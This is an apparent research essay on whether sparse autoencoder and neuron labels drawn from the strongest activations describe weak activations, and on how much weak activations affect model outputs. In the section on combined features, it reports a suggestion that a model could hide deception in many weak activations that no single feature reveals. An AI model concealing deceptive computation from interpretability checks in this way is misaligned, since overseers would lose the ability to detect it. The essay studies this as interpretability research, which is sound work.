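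Suppose each weak example has a 39% chance of looking unrelated, and strong examples never do. A judge that picks at random among the examples that look unrelated, or among all five if none does, will find a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2), the same as Llama. It will find a strong example among four weak ones only about 3% of the time (0.61⁴ × 0.2), because all four weak ones must look related and the judge must then guess correctly. Llama finds the strong example 13% of the time, so the strong examples of some features probably do stand out, as they would if the feature were graded or had a separate meaning in each range.

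The same assumptions also fit the first test. Under them, a judge shown four weak examples and an intruder that always looks unrelated would be right about 47% of the time, well above chance. On average, the weak examples look more like a mixture of related and unrelated texts than a coherent second category, though particular features could still have one.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both binary and limited to one meaning, because Llama did far better than chance on many pairs of deciles. The strength of this conclusion depends on how good Llama is at the task. If Llama always found the outsider for features that aren't both, those features would need to make up only 39% of the total to produce an average of 51%. If it found the outsider 78% of the time, matching the human score in the highest deciles of the first test, they would need to make up 53%. The conclusion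 is plausible, since Llama is unlikely to be a perfect judge, but the 51% average doesn't establish it alone.

They also saw no clear evidence of graded features. The results were lopsided, and distance between deciles explained accuracy well only for the highest ones. Each decile contains the same number of examples, but the range of strengths it covers can differ. If a feature's activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the mean strength is 0.05 in the lowest decile, 0.60 in the fifth, 1.92 in the ninth and 3.30 in the highest. The lowest and fifth deciles are therefore closer in strength than the top two. Even a perfectly graded feature would be easiest to judge when the highest decile was involved, although this wouldn't explain the lopsidedness.

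A test that took less compute used a small model to measure how similar the texts were, and it barely distinguished most deciles. Only the highest stood out, with scores of 0.64 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the surrounding text is similar across deciles and that the active token itself differs. The small model was poor at focusing on that token, and its scores correlated only moderately with human judgments (0.48).

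Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature, also from SmolLM2 135M, whose weaker examples are jumbled. The feature is active inside the documentation strings of Python code in its top seven deciles, but in a wide variety of text unrelated to code in the lower deciles.

Other features seem more consistent. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a news classifier with a feature for sports statistics. They grouped articles by the feature's highest activation in each one, and the classifier gave "Sports" a high probability in every group. But that probability is for the whole article, and the word that weakly activated the feature might have had nothing to do with statistics.

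### How much of the problem is in the dictionary

To find out how much of the jumble among weak examples comes from the dictionary, researchers can keep the model and change the dictionary.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders with transcoders trained on the same models and data. A language model labeled each feature and then used the label to distinguish active from inactive examples. The labels became less accurate as activations weakened, though more slowly for transcoders. The examples used to write the labels came equally from ten levels of activation strength, so the decline can't simply be due to leaving weak examples out.

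On Pythia-160M, a small language model, using a feature's label to judge whether a highlighted token activated the feature was 75% accurate for sparse autoencoders and 85% accurate for transcoders. On larger models, the only transcoders the researchers tested were skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, accuracy was 85% for skip transcoders and 81% for sparse autoencoders.

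Paulo and colleagues conclude that transcoder features probably represent a single concept over more of their range than sparse autoencoder features do. If so, the dictionary accounts for some of the decline seen with sparse autoencoders. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate dictionary errors. The sparse autoencoders read the layer's output and the transcoders read its input, so the two may have found different features.

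Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) checked both methods against a known answer in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active on any token. Each layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, the structure a sparse autoencoder is designed to find.

The researchers gave each dictionary as many features as the layer had neurons, so a perfect match was possible. For each neuron, they took the feature with the closest direction. The average cosine was 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder, or angles of about 62 and 45 degrees. Both angles are far larger than the 15-degree tilt used earlier to show how a misaligned direction produces false weak activations. The transcoder's features also matched the neurons more closely when the researchers changed the number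 of active features or used other dictionary designs.

Korznikov and colleagues think the sparse autoencoder did worse because it can reconstruct the output using convenient directions that the layer never used. They didn't compare features at different strengths, so we can't tell how much these errors contributed to weak activations. But they inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons at several levels of activation and judged that each responded to one concept, such as loud sounds. Weak activations can therefore look consistent in a model built to be sparse, although the neurons were judged by eye and the model had already removed the smallest values.

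Transcoders don't always do better on other measures. Shi and colleagues note that published results conflict on which method reproduces a layer's output more accurately at a given sparsity. One study found transcoders as good or better on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, while another found them worse in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy matters here because a dictionary can look cleaner by leaving out activity that is hard to interpret.

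That probably doesn't fully explain Paulo and colleagues' results. On Pythia-160M, replacing the layer with a plain transcoder increased the model's prediction error by 1.23%, slightly more than the 1.10% for the sparse autoencoder. A skip transcoder increased it by only 0.73%, and its labels were at least as accurate as the plain transcoder's.

Quirke and colleagues tried to remove weak activations by setting every active feature to exactly 1. This made the average feature easier to interpret, but it also produced very frequent features with no clear meaning, including one that was active on more than half of all tokens. If 99 clear features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and one unclear feature is active on 50%, then 99% of the features are clear, but the unclear one accounts for 83% of all activations.

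When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by frequency, ordinary transcoders scored slightly better than binary ones on SmolLM2 135M. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2 1.7B, the binary features still scored better after weighting. The binary dictionaries reproduced the model's behavior less accurately. Quirke and colleagues suspect, but can't prove, that the very frequent features contain information that would otherwise be in the low deciles, and that no dictionary can separate all of it into clear concepts. If they are right, a better dictionary would reduce but not eliminate the jumble among weak examples.

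### Image neurons just below their extremes

People have also judged examples from image networks, though for neurons rather than sparse autoencoder features. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images that activated a neuron most and least strongly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% when they were artificial images optimized for the neuron, compared with 50% by chance. The two new photographs also came from the extremes, so the test didn't cover the middle of the range.

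Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on neurons from two versions of ResNet-50 in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They used less extreme photographs but kept the references at the extremes. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time on the most extreme photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply when the more activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, and further at the 95th and 85th. With artificial references, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th.

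An image at the 99th percentile activates the neuron more strongly than 99% of images do. But in a collection of a million, 10,000 others activate it more, and the reference images came from the very top of that group. Neurons that people understood well at extreme activations were not reliably easy to understand at less extreme ones.

Some of this drop would occur even if every neuron had one graded meaning, because the less activating photograph also came from nearer the middle of the range, which made the two choices closer in strength. As with the snow and dog neuron, averaging over the whole image could also turn a strong local response into a moderate value.

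Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair because neurons might have a different function below their extreme activations. They thought this unlikely because the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. But a neuron with two functions can also produce a single peak. If two equally common groups of images have bell-shaped distributions of the same width, their combined distribution has one peak whenever their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. The tail of a common group's distribution can also hide a rare group. The distributions they show come from 15 neurons in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), not from the networks in the harder test.

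Images of the same thing can also produce very different activations. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a neuron in AlexNet, a 2012 image network, that seemed to detect monarch butterflies. Pictures of these butterflies appeared throughout the neuron's activation range, and 5.8% of them didn't activate it at all.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later ran a larger version of the test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They replaced the human judges with an automatic measure of image similarity and scored more than 70 million neurons and channels in 835 models. They again used only the most extreme images, so the test did not cover weak activations.

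### Why resemblance doesn't settle the cause

All these tests compare what a judge can see in the examples, which may not be what activates the feature. Quirke and colleagues describe a feature for "search" and related words. Its label got perfect scores when a language model tested it, yet the feature stayed inactive on some of these words in the example texts. Something that the label doesn't capture must determine when the feature activates.

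Strong and weak examples can therefore look alike and still have different causes, as with the Welsh sentence in the earlier lighthouse example. Interference between related concepts could easily produce this result. Suppose a feature for lighthouses overlaps with one for harbors. A harbor scene that mentions a lighthouse in passing might weakly activate the lighthouse feature only because the harbor feature is strongly active. A judge would see lighthouses in both the strong and weak examples and conclude they belong together.

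Examples can look different and share a cause. Suppose the Python documentation feature in SmolLM2 responds to dense punctuation. A bibliography, which has less punctuation, might then activate it weakly through the same components in the same proportions. But a judge who saw code in the strong examples and book titles in the weak ones might well conclude that the feature had two unrelated meanings. The feature could work this way, or its weak activations could come from entirely different components, and we can't tell which from its examples alone.

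## What goes wrong when labels come from the strongest examples

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, far more than people can label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. These models usually work from a feature's strongest examples, which was still standard practice in 2026, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). Researchers often test the labels on strong examples too, so a label can score well even if it fits few of the feature's weak activations.

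### From activations to a scored label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version of the usual pipeline for labeling features. The pipeline runs the model being studied on a large body of text, in their case 10 million tokens, and records where each feature is active and how strongly. Many researchers then select only the strongest examples, but Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of selecting them. A language model reads the selected examples, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short label. In their main setup, Llama 3.1 70B read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each.

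The last step is to score the label. A language model receives the label and some new excerpts, and predicts when the feature is active. The table shows three ways to do this, with the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each.

| Method | What the scoring model does | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token; the score is the correlation with the real values | $3,600 to $18,700 |
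| Detection | Decides whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt | About $590 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the tokens marked in an excerpt really are ones that activate the feature | About $680 |

When people rated how well labels fitted individual texts, their ratings correlated best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

Simulation takes so much compute that researchers usually run it on only a few excerpts, mixing the strongest examples with random ones. The strongest examples can therefore influence both the label and its score.

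### A perfect score for the wrong label

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million texts, and each of those 1,000 mentions a bow for a musical instrument or for archery.

| Activation deciles | Average activation | Violin bows | Other instruments' bows | Archery bows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 8th and 9th | 6 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| 5th to 7th | 3 | 90 | 150 | 60 |
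| Lowest four | 1 | 40 | 120 | 240 |

A language model that reads only the top decile will label the feature "violin bows". The next table compares this label with two broader ones. The correlations cover all million texts, on the assumption that no inactive text fits any of the labels.

| Label | Share of top decile it fits | Share of all active texts it fits | Correlation with activation |
|---|---|---|---|
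| Violin bows | 100% | 35% | 0.76 |
| Bows for any instrument | 100% | 70% | 0.82 |
| Bows for instruments or archery | 100% | 100% | 0.78 |

All three labels score perfectly on the top decile. That test can't show that "violin bows" leaves out cellos, or that the feature also responds to archery, because all the texts that count against the label have weaker activations.

Testing on all deciles reveals the problem, but the score can still look fairly good. In a detection test with 100 active texts from across the range and 100 random inactive ones, a scorer that applied the label "violin bows" perfectly would correctly classify 35 of the active texts and all the inactive ones. Its accuracy would be 67.5%, even though the label misses 65 of the 100 active texts.

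Correlation uses every text, but strong activations affect it more. In this example, it gives nearly the same score to the narrowest label and the one that fits everything, and it gives the highest score to the label that leaves out archery.

### Audits of labels that scored well

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored the labels by simulation. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fitted the label.

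On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the texts that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the texts that activated them fitted the labels. (Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, but in the terms used here they are sensitivity and specificity.) A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The percentages depend on the mix of texts in the test, so we can't infer from them how often the labels would fit in ordinary text.

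The original scores had missed these errors because they came from only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but this affects the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance of that is about 0.5%. Five random excerpts would also miss an equally rare second meaning among the weak activations about 99.5% of the time.

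The audit counted every activation above zero and didn't sort the errors by strength, so it can't show how many came from weak activations. It also studied neurons, which are often polysemantic.

Sparse autoencoder features can have high-scoring labels that are too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's active examples. Among the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of their new texts. Poor imitation did not explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of other real examples.

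### Changing which examples the labeler sees

Paulo and colleagues tested the effect of top examples by labeling more than 500 features from Gemma 2 9B in different ways. They scored every label on 100 active excerpts, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones. The table gives median scores. For the embedding score, a small model computes how similar each excerpt is to the label, and the score measures how well that similarity separates active from inactive excerpts. Labels assigned to the wrong features scored about 0.51 on all three measures.

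| Examples shown to the labeler | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random active examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The differences are small partly because labels based on top examples were more accurate on inactive text but less accurate on active text, where their accuracy fell faster toward the lowest deciles. Half of the test excerpts were inactive, so the gain on those could offset the loss on the others.

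Even the better labels leave a lot undescribed. If the scorer had made no mistakes on inactive text, a detection accuracy of 0.74 would mean it recognized only 48% of the active excerpts. Detection accuracy rose from 0.71 with 10 examples to 0.74 with 40, but didn't improve further with 60. Labels that people wrote for 100 of the features also scored 0.74, so the labeler's skill doesn't seem to be the main limit.

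### Patterns that the top examples hide

The strongest examples also depend on the collection of text they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for patterns in the ten sentences from each of four datasets that most strongly activated each BERT neuron studied. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described dated events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

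In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, all of the top ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any of the top ten from the other. If the researchers had pooled those two datasets, the top ten would have shown only one of the patterns, and the other would have appeared at lower activations.

This doesn't mean that BERT uses each neuron for several purposes. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction is a meaningful unit, and even weaker evidence that the pattern holds at lower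 activations.

Ronge and colleagues found labels that failed in other ways in features of Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", and one labeled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts was active on "morsel" and "morals". The features seem to respond to the letters "coff" and "mor". When the researchers suppressed the coffee feature, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. Another feature, whose label mentioned wine and coffee, responded mainly to phrases such as "cup of", including "cup of poison", but not to the word "coffee" alone.

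Ronge and colleagues don't report that "coffin" activates the feature more weakly than "coffee", so the example doesn't establish that strong and weak activations differ in mechanism. If the feature responds to spelling, both words activate it through the same mechanism, even though the label fits only one of them. The bow feature could be similar if it responds to the word "bow" in certain contexts.

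In the most extreme case reported, a feature labeled as discussions of climate change was active on 96.7% of all tokens. Even if 1% of tokens were about climate change, the label would fit only about 1% of the feature's activations.

Activations in the middle of the range can reveal associations that the strongest ones don't. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small image network to recognize squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, each shape was in its own part of the picture, with squares on the left. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares and showed no sign of this bias. But of six random images with "square" scores near zero, three showed other shapes on the left.

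The network may add up evidence from shape and position, with a heart on the left providing only the position evidence. The weak score would then come from part of the computation that produces the strong ones, but a label such as "large squares" would leave that part out.

O'Mahony and colleagues also used mid-range images to correct biases in a larger network. One task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 1% of the training images. Retraining the last layer on selected mid-range images raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. In a similar test with birds against misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 68.4% to 87.8%. The method also relied on clustering the images and on a person inspecting the clusters, so the gains can't be attributed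 to the mid-range images alone. The scores were for known classes at the network's output, and features inside a network may behave differently.

### Scoring labels on all inputs

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people check labels for image neurons across the whole range of activations. They scored each label by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the labeled concept. Checking all 50,000 images in the dataset this way would cost about $600 per label. The raters also made mistakes about 23% of the time. For a rare concept that appears in only 50 of the 50,000 images, rating each image once would produce about 11,500 false positives.

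The researchers therefore used an image model to pick the images likely to affect the correlation most, then gave those images less weight to correct for the selection. They combined three ratings per image with the image model's estimate. This cut the cost to $2.16 per label, about a fortieth of what the same accuracy would otherwise cost.

In a study of 1,000 labels for 200 neurons, the best labeling method had an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was a one-concept version of Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, and the only method in the study designed to fit the whole range of activations. Newer methods that used language models to describe the images that activate a neuron most strongly did no better than simpler ones, partly because their labels were too specific.

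The winning method came from the same research group, and the methods differed in more than their choice of examples. Correlation also depends heavily on strong activations, as the bow example shows, so scores this low suggest that the labels often fit even the strong activations poorly.

### The case for top examples

Top examples are the clearest, and a person or model can get an idea of a feature from just a few. Two cases from Paulo and colleagues show that using examples from the whole range of activations can make a label either better or much worse. For one feature, top examples led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things, with a detection accuracy of 0.74. Examples from the whole range added words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and accuracy rose to 0.93. For another feature, top examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Examples from the whole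 range led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

If weak activations are mostly noise, a label based on top examples may correctly describe what the feature represents, even though it fits few of the weak examples. A label that also covered the noise would be longer and less useful. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the 2025 version of their study, Oikarinen and colleagues also accept that top examples may be enough for sparse autoencoder features, which are less polysemantic than neurons.

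### Attempts to repair the labels

The simplest fix is stratified sampling, which takes examples from every part of the range. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, it raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77 but produced some labels that were too broad. Delisle and Tan combine up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the active range, so the labeler sees the clearest cases alongside weaker ones.

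Another option is to give a unit several labels. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, used language models to split a neuron's description into separate meanings and revise each one based on how well it predicted activations. They found about two to five meanings per neuron in three language models. The revisions raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. The comparison version had the same number of meanings, so the gain came from revising the labels. The method still starts from strongly activating text, so it would miss a meaning that appears only among weak activations.

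The 2025 version of Oikarinen and colleagues' study, which used an image model in place of human raters, provides better evidence for giving a neuron several labels. For neurons in ResNet-50, one version of linear explanations had an average correlation of 0.18 using one concept and 0.29 using an average of 4.4 concepts.

The method of La Rosa and colleagues, which labels different activation ranges separately, did less well on the same test. Its correlation was 0.15 with up to three concepts for each of five ranges, and 0.10 with one concept per range. An older method, which uses up to three concepts to describe only the highest activations, had a correlation of 0.14. Part of the problem may be that the list of concepts lacked the animal species needed to describe many of these neurons.

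Testing a label on inactive examples related to it can show that the label is too broad. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so randomly chosen inactive texts rarely have anything to do with the label. For the bow feature, a better test would include a ship's bow and a bow tie, which would show that "the word bow" is too broad. Delisle and Tan find such examples by choosing texts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

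Labels can fail to distinguish between similar features. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee-related features from one layer and wrote ten words or phrases to match each label. The feature with the matching label was the most active in only two of the five sets. Near misses can reveal this kind of failure, but someone still has to write a better label.

The system in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects labels from three language models and scores from three tests, then shows a human expert where they disagree. The expert decides whether the labels missed a shared spelling, missed a shared context, or had no coherent pattern to describe. A classifier then extends these judgments to the rest of the dictionary, which had 16,384 features in the case study. The expert's categories separate bad labels from bad features, which a single score can't do. The "coff" feature, for example,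 would count as a missed spelling. But three models given only strong examples could easily produce the same narrow label.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) labels a feature without choosing examples, by translating the feature's direction into words. A feature adds the same direction to the reconstruction however strongly it activates, so the label can describe what the feature contributes, but not which inputs activate it weakly.

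## How much weak activations affect the output

If a feature's weak activations don't affect what the model does, it hardly matters what causes them or whether the feature's label fits them.

Bricken and colleagues argue that large activations have larger effects on a model's predictions, so interpreting those correctly matters most. Their argument is strong for their one-layer model, where a feature's activation affects the scores for each possible next token through only fixed weights and a rescaling step. Ablating an activation of 8 therefore changes the scores about four times as much as ablating an activation of 2. Ablating the Arabic-script feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script where the feature was highly active and, to a lesser degree, where it was about half as active.

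In a deeper model, later layers process the feature's contribution in non-linear ways. One layer might respond fully to an activation of 2 and no more strongly to a larger one, so 2 and 8 would have the same effect. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "watertight argument" for such models. They rely partly on conjectures, such as that deeper models contain many linear pathways. They also rely on continuity, which guarantees that an activation close enough to zero has little effect but doesn't determine how close it has to be.

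### Weighting activations by their size

Even if each weak activation has a small effect, there are far more of them. One way to weigh rare strong activations against common weak ones is to calculate the contribution to expected value:

contribution = activation × probability of that activation

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, with an activation of 1 on 9,000 of them, 5 on 900 and 10 on 100. The activations add up to 14,500. The strongest 1% of active tokens contribute 1,000 of that total, or 7%, and the weakest 90% contribute 9,000, or 62%.

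Strong activations of curve neuron 3b:379 were too rare to see on an ordinary density plot, so the neuron hardly looked like a curve detector. The OpenAI researchers weighted the plot by activation to get the 55% share for curves and imperfect curves mentioned earlier. They considered this estimate conservative because strong activations may have a disproportionately large effect. For example, some layers use max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each neighborhood.

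The measure assumes that the model is equally sensitive to the feature every time. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, derive what this leaves out. For small changes at one token position, the average effect of removing a feature has the size

average activation × average sensitivity + covariance of the two

A feature's sensitivity is how much the output changes per unit of its activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on one text, where its sensitivity is 0, and 2 on another, where its sensitivity is 0.5. The strong activation accounts for 80% of the average activation, but only the weak one affects the output. Multiplying the average activation by the average sensitivity gives 1.25 (5 × 0.25). The actual average effect is 0.5, which is lower because the covariance between activation and sensitivity is −0.75. Guo and colleagues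 tested features from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and for a substantial share of them the covariance was larger in magnitude than the product of the averages.

### Top Impact in an image network

Oikarinen and Weng measured effects directly. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's performance changed on each of 50,000 images. A neuron's impact on an image is

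½ × (correct answers gained / total correct answers + loss avoided / total loss)

where the gains come from having the neuron in place. They then sorted the images by how strongly they activated the neuron. Top Impact is the share of the total impact that comes from a given fraction of the images at the top of this list, ignoring whether each impact is positive or negative. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would have a Top Impact of 10%.

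The last column of the table shows what Top Impact would be if activations followed an exponential distribution and impact were proportional to activation. For the top fraction β of activations, Top Impact would be β(1 − ln β).

| Most activating images | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons | Exponential example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
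| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% | 33% |
| 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% | 85% |

The small shares for the top images are compatible with the claim that strong activations matter more. Across all neurons, an image in the top 0.2% has about 7.6 times the average impact, while one in the lower half has about 0.45 times the average. The top images have a small share of the total mainly because there are few of them. The similarity to the exponential example may be partly a coincidence, since real neurons vary and their activations may be distributed quite differently. But the example shows that even if impact were strictly proportional to activation strength, the top images would still have a small share.

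Ignoring the sign of each impact may also exaggerate the importance of weak activations. Suppose a neuron lowers the loss by 0.1 on each of 100 strongly activating images. On 900 weakly activating images, it lowers the loss by 0.01 half the time and raises it by 0.01 the other half. The strong images account for only 10 of the 19 units of absolute change in loss, or 53%. But the weak changes cancel out, so all of the neuron's net benefit comes from the strong images.

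These small changes could be side effects that the network would do just as well without, even though they aren't measurement error. Reporting the signed totals for each part of the range would help show how much of the effect is useful.

The accuracy term can make small effects look large. If the network classifies 38,000 images correctly and has an average loss of 1, one changed answer counts as much as a change of 1.3 in the loss. A weak activation can have that much impact just by changing the network's answer on one borderline image.

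Setting a neuron to zero also removes its usual background level. If its activation is around 0.4 on nearly every image, later layers may depend on that level even though it carries no information about the image. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid this problem.

### Single features in language models

In language models, the strength of a single activation can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, ablated features of two small Gemma models at several tokens each and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. The choice of token accounted for 67.4% of the variance in the effect, more than the choice of feature and dictionary combined. Activation strength, its rank and the token's position together explained only 0.5% of this variation between tokens.

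That result doesn't show that weak activations matter as much as strong ones. Noël tested at most six tokens per feature and chose them from those where the feature was most active. Activation strength might explain more of the variation if the test covered its whole range.

Features can also differ greatly in how much they affect the output relative to how much they contribute to the model's internal activity. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating one feature barely changed this probability, while ablating another raised it to 40.3%, even though the first ablation changed the model's internal activity four times as much. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

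*Beyond Input Activations* (2025) compares activation strength with the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in a feature would alter the output. By this measure, many strongly active features had little influence, and only a few weakly active ones seemed to have any. This supports ignoring most weak activations, but it is also a reason not to assume that a strongly active feature influences the output.

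### The argument from combinations

Removing features one at a time can miss effects that depend on several of them. In an online discussion of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet results, one researcher argued that unexplained weak activations matter because later computations may combine them. Suppose a later feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and positive sentiment:

activation = ReLU(bridge + sentiment − 3)

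A bridge activation of 8 by itself produces a downstream activation of 5. A bridge activation of 2 and a sentiment activation of 2 together produce a downstream activation of 1. Someone who understands the bridge feature only when it is strong can explain the first result but not the second.

The researcher also raised the possibility that a model could represent deception through weak activations of several features, none of which would look suspicious alone. Suppose 20 features, each contributing 0.3, feed a later feature with a bias of −5. Their total is 6, so the later feature has an activation of 1. Removing one feature lowers this to 0.7, and removing any four switches it off. The researcher mentioned some evidence against this idea in the case of code errors. When Anthropic ablated a single feature, the model continued faulty code as if it had no error.

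Another participant suggested reading a feature only when its activation is above about half its maximum. This would hide most of the noise and make the display easier to read, but the weak activations would still be available to the model. The cutoff could hide most of the feature's total activation. If a feature is active on a million tokens and its activations follow an exponential distribution, its maximum will be roughly 14 times its average. Only about one active token in a thousand will exceed half the maximum, and those tokens will account for about 0.8% of the total activation. The cutoff would also rise as researchers collected more text and found a higher maximum.

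### Removing weak activations together

A more direct test is to remove many weak activations at once and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, a 2024 experiment on the small model Pythia-70M, tried four rules for choosing which activations to remove:

- the lowest few on each token
- those below a percentage of the feature's maximum
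- those in the feature's lowest percentiles
- those below a single threshold for all features

The single threshold worked best. It could halve the number of active features per token while raising the prediction loss by only about 0.08, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 8%. The reconstruction error rose too. At least some of the weak activations carried information that the model used, because removing activations that only helped the dictionary reproduce noise should have increased the reconstruction error without making predictions worse.

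The experiment doesn't show how much less effect weak activations have than strong ones, because it didn't remove an equal number of strong or randomly chosen activations for comparison. The success of the single threshold suggests that an activation's absolute size matters more than its size relative to the feature's maximum. An activation of 1 may be weak for a feature that reaches 50 but strong for one that reaches 1.5. Labels usually become unreliable at the low end of each feature's range, which may not be where activations have the least effect.

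Other researchers have removed small values from language models to make them run faster. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) sets entries in a layer's input to zero when their absolute values fall below a threshold. This works well in practice, although a small entry can have a large effect if the weights that multiply it are large. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) tested how many entries models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families can lose while keeping at least 99% of their accuracy. Larger models could generally lose a larger share.

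These results concern individual entries in a layer's list of numbers, and removing small entries is not the same as removing weak features. A feature's direction usually spreads over many entries, so even a strong feature may contribute only a little to each one.

The apparent effect of a weak activation also depends on where researchers measure it. In dictionaries that keep only the highest values, a small change upstream can switch a later feature on or off. Suppose the cutoff is 3 and a later feature's score rises by 0.4, from 2.8 to 3.2. Its activation jumps from 0 to 3.2, eight times as far as the score moved. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that reducing one upstream feature by just 10% changed which later features were active in 19–25% of cases. When a feature crossed the cutoff after a full ablation, its activation typically moved 5.7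 to 10.1 times as far as its score. If researchers measure the change in later features' activations, a weak activation could therefore seem to have a large effect that comes mainly from the dictionary's cutoff.

### Whether later layers damp small changes

In theory, a model that computes with overlapping features needs some way to suppress interference before it builds up. Small changes should then have less effect than we would expect from their size.

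Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found a pattern that fits this theory. They rotated GPT-2 Small's internal activity at an early layer toward random directions. The output hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activity with the same average and covariance as real activity, the output began to change immediately.

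A single weak activation is much smaller than that. If the model's activity has a length of 60, adding a perpendicular activation of 1 rotates it by about one degree. Adding 300 such activations, all perpendicular to each other, rotates it by about 16 degrees.

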